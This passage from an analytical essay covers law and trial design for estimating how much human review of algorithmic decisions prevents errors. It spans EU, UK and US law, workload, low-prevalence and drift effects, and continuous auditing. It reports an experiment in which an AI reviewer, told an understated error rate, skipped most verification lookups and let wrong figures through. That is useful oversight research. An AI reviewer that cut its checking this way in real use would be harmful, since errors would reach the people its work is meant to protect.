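The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A day later, White reported that the European Parliament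 still had to settle its own (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

British law is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can make most such decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender could therefore probably withhold routine review at random if every applicant could still request human intervention. An office that decides disability benefits would find this harder because it relies on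 health data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override an output. It doesn't generally require anyone to check every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agency could argue that withholding review at random complies if a supervisor watches the whole system and can step in, but courts haven't yet ruled on this.

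The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 of the AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

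The Act also lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment extended this to more kinds of product. But Article 60, which sets the terms for these tests, is poorly suited to withholding review at random. It covers tests only before a system goes on the market or into service, so an agency can't use it for an algorithm it already relies on. Outside law enforcement, participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. A test can normally last at most six months.

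### American law

US law gives people no general right to a human reviewer, but the Constitution requires *due process*, meaning fair procedures when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out how to decide which procedures are necessary. Judges weigh the person's interest, the government's costs, the risk of a wrong decision, and the "probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards". A trial of human review would estimate something very close to that value, so it could help a court decide whether the Constitution requires review. However, the agency might first have to persuade a court to allow the trial.

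Three court cases from the 1970s deal with experiments on people receiving public assistance. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered two compulsory work programmes in New York. The larger covered areas with about a quarter of the state's caseload under the main federal welfare programme for families, and the smaller covered areas with about 2.5%. Recipients argued that applying the rules only in some areas denied them equal protection of the law.

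The court disagreed. It held that a state may try a policy in some areas to decide whether to extend it to others. It also gave weight to the programmes' limited duration and the federal government's power to end them early. The court did not require consent. While the case was in progress, the state could have continued with volunteers, but it declined because a voluntary version would not have produced the information it wanted.

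The ruling gives experimenters less help than it first seems to. New York chose whole areas rather than randomly assigning individuals, and the court had in mind an experiment "designed for the good of all, including the participants". The court was also more cautious about procedure. Under a state rule, a recipient who refused work and then lost a hearing went without benefits for 30 days, even if she immediately agreed to comply. Recipients said this made asking for a hearing too risky. The Second Circuit barred the state from enforcing the suspension in the two programmes until the courts had settled whether it was valid. Withholding review from a claimant looks more like this burden on hearings than like testing a work programme in one county.

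In *California Welfare Rights Organization v. Richardson* (1972), a federal district court upheld the federal government's approval of an experiment in which California charged some Medicaid patients small fees for visits and prescriptions. The Second Circuit later cited the case for the point that federal welfare law let the responsible cabinet secretary waive its usual requirements for any project he judged likely to promote the law's objectives. The case concerned a secretary's powers under a statute, and it doesn't establish that an agency may suspend a constitutional safeguard.

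*Crane v. Mathews* (1976) dealt with similar fees in Georgia. The court treated the patients as research subjects and blocked the experiment until an ethics board had considered whether it put them at risk. The federal government later exempted many studies of public benefit programmes from its research-ethics rules, including studies of the procedures for obtaining benefits. A federally supported trial of human review might therefore not need an ethics board's approval today, but due process would still apply. None of the three courts decided whether a state may use a lottery to choose who gets a human reviewer.

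### Adding review instead of removing it

An agency can keep whatever review the law requires and assign an additional check at random, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals in effect did with its quality reviewers. Nobody has less protection than before, so most of the objections no longer apply.

The disadvantage of a lottery over a second check is that it doesn't measure the effect of the first, which is the one in question. In the invented example, the lottery might show that the second check removes 30 of the 220 remaining errors, but it wouldn't measure the 100 that the first check prevented. The second reviewer also gets the harder errors, because the first has already corrected the easy ones. First reviewers may also take less care if they know that a colleague may look at the case later.

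The agency could also randomise how thorough the review is, giving some cases five minutes and others twenty. If the longer reviews prevented no more errors, the agency could save a lot of staff time. It still wouldn't know whether a five-minute review prevents any errors.

### Delaying review

Under another design, everyone gets a review, but a lottery decides whether it happens immediately or after 30 days. The algorithm's output takes effect during the wait. If experts check both groups on day 30, before the delayed reviews begin, they can compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions just as they would in a full lottery.

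The agency can no longer study long-term outcomes, because both groups have had a review by the end of the month. It can measure missed rent payments in the first 30 days but not evictions a year later.

Two US Supreme Court cases suggest when delaying review might be acceptable. In *Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because people who won later would receive the payments they had missed. It had refused to allow this in *Goldberg*, where the recipients might have had nothing else to live on. In the EU, delaying review would probably require the same legal authority as withholding it, because the automated decision would already have taken effect.

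### Limiting the trial to safer decisions

An agency could limit a trial of withholding review to cases that the algorithm decides in the claimant's favour. Claimants whose claims are approved are unlikely to complain that nobody checked them. Most of the errors would be overpayments, which harm the agency more than the claimant unless the agency later demands the money back. But the trial would not measure how many wrongful refusals review prevents, and preventing those is usually the main reason for having reviewers. Article 22 also makes no exception for favourable decisions.

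A favourable output can also cause harm. If an algorithm wrongly passes a woman's mammogram as normal, she may have an untreated cancer. It therefore makes more sense to limit a trial to decisions that the institution can reverse before they do serious harm. The results would not apply to irreversible decisions, where reviewers may take more care and the algorithm may make different mistakes.

### Review on request

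If everyone can ask for a reviewer, the agency could randomise only routine review. This fits British law well, but it makes the effect of review harder to detect. Suppose 30% of people with a wrong decision ask for a review, and reviewers correct 62.5% of those errors. Among 5,000 people with no routine review, 48 of the 160 affected by an error would ask, and reviewers would correct 30. That leaves 130 errors, compared with 110 in the group with routine review, so the difference shrinks from 50 to 20. Detecting it would take about 23,000 cases per group instead of 4,100.

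The smaller difference measures how much better automatic review is than review on request. That may be what an agency wants to know if it is considering ending routine checks but would have to keep the right to request a review. It doesn't show what review achieves compared with no review.

An agency could instead leave routine procedures alone and randomise the letter people get with a decision. Half would get the usual letter, and half would get one that clearly explains how to ask for a reviewer. Suppose the clearer letter raises requests from 5% to 15% and lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. Dividing 0.3 points by the 10-point rise in requests gives three errors prevented for every 100 extra reviews. This assumes that the letter affects errors only through requests, and the result applies only to people whom a letter can persuade to ask. Those who never ask, perhaps because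 they are ill or don't read the language well, may be the ones who most need a reviewer.

### Recording the output first

The least objectionable design is to review every case but record the algorithm's output before the reviewer sees it. Nobody loses protection, and where experts can establish the right answer from the file, the agency can count the algorithm's errors without an unreviewed group. The agency can't observe the harm that a blocked output would have caused, or any harm from waiting for a reviewer, and for decisions like bail it may be left with a wide range of estimates. An agency should normally try this design first, and consider withholding review at random only if a narrower range could change what it does.

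### Stopping rules and compensation

If an agency withholds review at random, stopping the trial early can limit the harm but makes the estimate less reliable. A trial is more likely to cross the stopping threshold when chance has inflated the measured benefit, so trials that stop early tend to overstate the true benefit.

The agency can also promise to re-examine every unreviewed case at the end, correct the errors and compensate the people affected. If each error does $500 of harm, compensation for the 50 extra errors among 5,000 unreviewed cases would cost $25,000, plus staff time. Re-examining the reviewed cases in the same way would also give the researchers the correct answers for both groups. The agency should promise compensation to both groups, because otherwise people without a reviewer would have more reason to report their losses, and review would look more useful than it was.

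Compensation works best when the harm is a late payment. It can't undo a month spent in jail, so a court that can't lawfully or decently withhold review shouldn't expect a compensation fund to make a randomized trial acceptable.

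## Does an estimate hold once the system changes?

A trial measures one group of reviewers checking one version of an algorithm, and the trial itself may change how they work. The result may therefore not hold for the years that an agency will want to rely on it.

### Workload

Suppose the agency in the invented example has enough staff to spend five minutes on each of its 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 62.5% of the errors in that time. For the trial, the agency randomly exempts half the cases from review. Unless the reviewers get other work, they now have ten minutes per case. If they catch the same share of the remaining errors in the second five minutes as in the first, the capture rate rises to 1 − 0.375², or 86%.

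At that rate, the trial would suggest that review catches 275 of the algorithm's 320 errors. If reviewers still introduce 100 errors, the net reduction is 175. Once every case is reviewed again, the time per case drops back to five minutes and the net reduction falls to 100. The trial has therefore overstated the benefit by three-quarters.

Time does seem to matter this much in some jobs. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual American patent examiners through promotions that cut the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

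Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, analyse a related problem in health programmes whose staff contact patients who stop taking their medicine. In their mathematical model, once a fixed number of staff are busy enough, enrolling more patients shrinks the measured benefit, and a bigger trial can be less likely to detect it. They recommend that trials report the level of service along with the effect, which for human review would mean the minutes spent per case. The agency could also move half its reviewers to other work during the trial, which would keep the time per case at five minutes.

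A trial that randomises advice can overstate how many errors review will prevent later, because the judge sees a recommendation in only some of the trial's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who gives way to the algorithm more readily the more often he sees its advice. Suppose his chance of giving way is 20% when he has hardly ever seen the advice, and rises linearly to 60% when he sees it in every case. During a trial that shows it in half the cases, his chance is 40%. Out of 100 wrong recommendations in cases he would have decided correctly by himself, he would reject 60 during the trial but only 40 once he sees advice in every case.

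The bias could also go the other way. The same paper models judges who become less responsive after seeing many high-risk warnings or many mistakes. Its evidence comes from simulations based on the Dane County data, so it shows what could happen, not how real judges behave. It also explains why the test for effects between cases in Dane County could easily have missed this effect. The test reshuffles the order of the cases, which doesn't change the share with advice.

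### Being watched

Reviewers may also try harder when they know researchers are counting their mistakes. If they took eight minutes per case instead of five, the capture rate in the example would rise from 62.5% to 79%.

The clearest measurements of this effect come from hospitals that check whether staff clean their hands. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared 3,047 pairs of observations, matched by occupation, department, time and place. Staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when the observer was obvious and 55% when the observer was covert. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses but 11 for physicians, so open observation would also have distorted the comparison between the two professions.

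The size of the effect could be quite different in human review, because cleaning one's hands takes less skill than finding an error in a file, and trying harder may not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information. An agency can look for the effect by comparing time per case and override rates before, during and after the study, since software records both without an observer. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method*, did something similar in a German intensive care unit, where Wi-Fi dispensers logged every use of hand sanitiser over six weeks and an observer attended only ten sessions.

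### Rarer errors

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. If the same thing happens when people look for an algorithm's mistakes, they will catch a smaller share of them as the algorithm improves and mistakes become rarer.

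In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had seen one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change significantly. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

This reluctance leads reviewers to introduce fewer errors as well as catch fewer. Suppose a new version of the algorithm makes 80 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 320. If reviewers behaved exactly as before, they would catch 50 errors and introduce about 102, so review would add 52 errors overall. If they became more reluctant and overrode only 0.3% of right outputs, the standard model of such judgements implies a capture rate of about 45%. They would then catch 36 errors and introduce 30, so review would prevent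 six errors overall despite the lower capture rate. In both cases, the old estimate of 100 errors prevented does not hold for the new version.

A reviewer who weighs effort sensibly would also catch a smaller share of errors as an algorithm improved. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate, *q*, checks until further searching isn't worth the effort. Wrong drafts then get through at a fixed rate, *t*, whatever *q* is, so the share of errors caught is 1 − *t*/*q*. In Lijo's example of when to stop checking drafts, *t* equals the threshold of about 0.85%. The reviewer would catch 91% of errors if 10% of drafts were wrong, 57% if 2% were, and none if the error rate were below the threshold.

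There is less evidence about people checking real algorithms. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a T among similar shapes, with help from simulated software that drew a box around its answer. Sometimes there was no T and the software boxed another shape, a mistake anyone could spot by looking inside the box. People overlooked more of these mistakes when the software was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. But each person in the 95% group saw only two such cases, and a follow-up experiment found a similar trend that was not statistically significant.

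Adding reviewers may not reduce missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's answers usually reduced misses, but not when only 10% of the items were targets. Individuals in one of its studies missed more than half of those targets. When each person misses more than half the errors, a majority vote tends to miss even more. For example, if three people each independently miss 60% of errors, their majority vote misses 65%.

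An agency could instead plant known errors to keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research on remedies has found the effect hard to reduce, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted errors also measure the capture rate poorly, because they make errors more common than usual.

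### Different errors

An update can change the kinds of error an algorithm makes as well as their number. Suppose 240 of the 320 errors in the example are obvious and 80 are subtle, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. An update then fixes 200 of the obvious errors:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 240 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 80 | 80 |
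| Caught errors | 192 + 8 = 200 | 32 + 8 = 40 |
| Capture rate | 62.5% | 33% |
| Introduced errors | 100 | about 100 |
| Net errors prevented | 100 | about −60 |

The reviewers are as good as they were before, but the agency would now make fewer errors without them.

Some kinds of error are much easier to catch than others. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs containing planted errors, with a limit on how many figures it could look up. It caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company, but only 44 to 67% of each other kind of error. If an agency records what share of each kind its reviewers catch, it can run a new version of the system on old cases, count the errors of each kind, and predict how many of them reviewers will catch. The prediction assumes that reviewers still catch each kind at the same rate. This method is quicker than another long trial, whose results may come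 out only after a newer version has appeared, as MASAI's did.

### An algorithm that gets worse

Software can also deteriorate without an update, for example when a fault corrupts its inputs. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

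Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The researchers had actually scripted the recommendations, which were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so by this measure their review added about nine errors per 100 cases. In the last block every output was wrong, so their capture rate was also 58%, though guessing would have given 50%. Researchers running a trial during the first block would have concluded that review was harmful, while those running one during the last would have found that it prevented more than half of all errors.

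Few participants realised that anything had changed. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which should have made them less likely to follow it. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady. But in the last block, they were right only 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for participants who saw it before answering.

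The decline was unusually fast and steep, and participants had little information about the patients. In the last block, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound that didn't match the recording, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. The experiment can't show how often doctors at work would miss a real malfunction, but its result is a good reason not to rely on reviewers to report one.

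### What reviewers believe about the error rate

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In *Counting the Bandages*, published in October 2026, Lijo directly tested the effect of a false error rate. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and no people took part.

It checked 40 AI-written briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up the source of every figure. According to the instructions, each lookup would take three minutes and each missed error would lose ten hours. Looking up all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes, so doing this for every brief was worthwhile if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

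When Lijo told the reviewer the actual rate, 30%, no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the finished briefs. It made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and none in 29 of the 40. Based on the time values in the instructions, understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm.

The reviewer could still recognise errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. It stopped looking lines up because the instructions made checking seem not worth the effort. Warning it to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still had a wrong figure.

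The result is not direct evidence about human reviewers, who may not calculate so literally. But an institution that uses AI reviewers should update the error rate in the reviewers' instructions whenever the algorithm changes. Updating it in staff training would also be sensible.

### A small permanent sample

An institution can keep checking a small random sample of cases for as long as it uses the algorithm, rather than relying on one trial. The legal scholar Nicholson Price similarly suggests that experts spot-check medical AI products or audit random samples over time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In an interview with Michigan Law, he said that monitoring should cover the combination of human and AI.

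For human review, the audit of overrides and accepted outputs described earlier would continue. Auditors would choose the sample after reviewers had finished, so reviewers could not take extra care over the sampled cases. Because the audit would never end, any effect of being watched would become part of normal working conditions.

Suppose the institution in the example handles 10,000 cases a month and checks 5% of accepted outputs. It expects to find about six missed errors a month. If it investigates whenever it finds 12 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every four years. If the true number of missed errors doubles, the institution has a 54% chance of noticing in the first month and a 90% chance of noticing within three. A smaller office, or one where each check takes hours, would take longer to notice.

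If experts can't establish the right answer from the file, the institution could permanently exempt a random 1% of cases from review, where the law allows it. Reviewers would have only 1% more time for the rest, so the workload problem would almost disappear. But detecting the benefit in the example would take about 2,400 exempt cases, or two years at 100 a month, and the algorithm might well change before then.

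### When to make a fresh estimate

A new version of the algorithm, a different cut-off or a large change in the time per case should prompt a fresh estimate. The institution usually knows about these changes in advance, so it can raise the share of accepted outputs it checks from 5% to, say, 20% for the first few months.

Other changes are unplanned. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and software developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, using tools that track how common a condition is and which groups of patients the system is used on. A benefits office could similarly track the share of claims its algorithm refuses and the mix of people applying. It should also track the override rate, because a sudden rise or fall suggests something has changed.

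The institution should store the algorithm's version number with every case and avoid averaging results from before and after a change. If the sample turns up six missed errors a month for 11 months and 12 in the month after an update, the yearly average is only 6.5.
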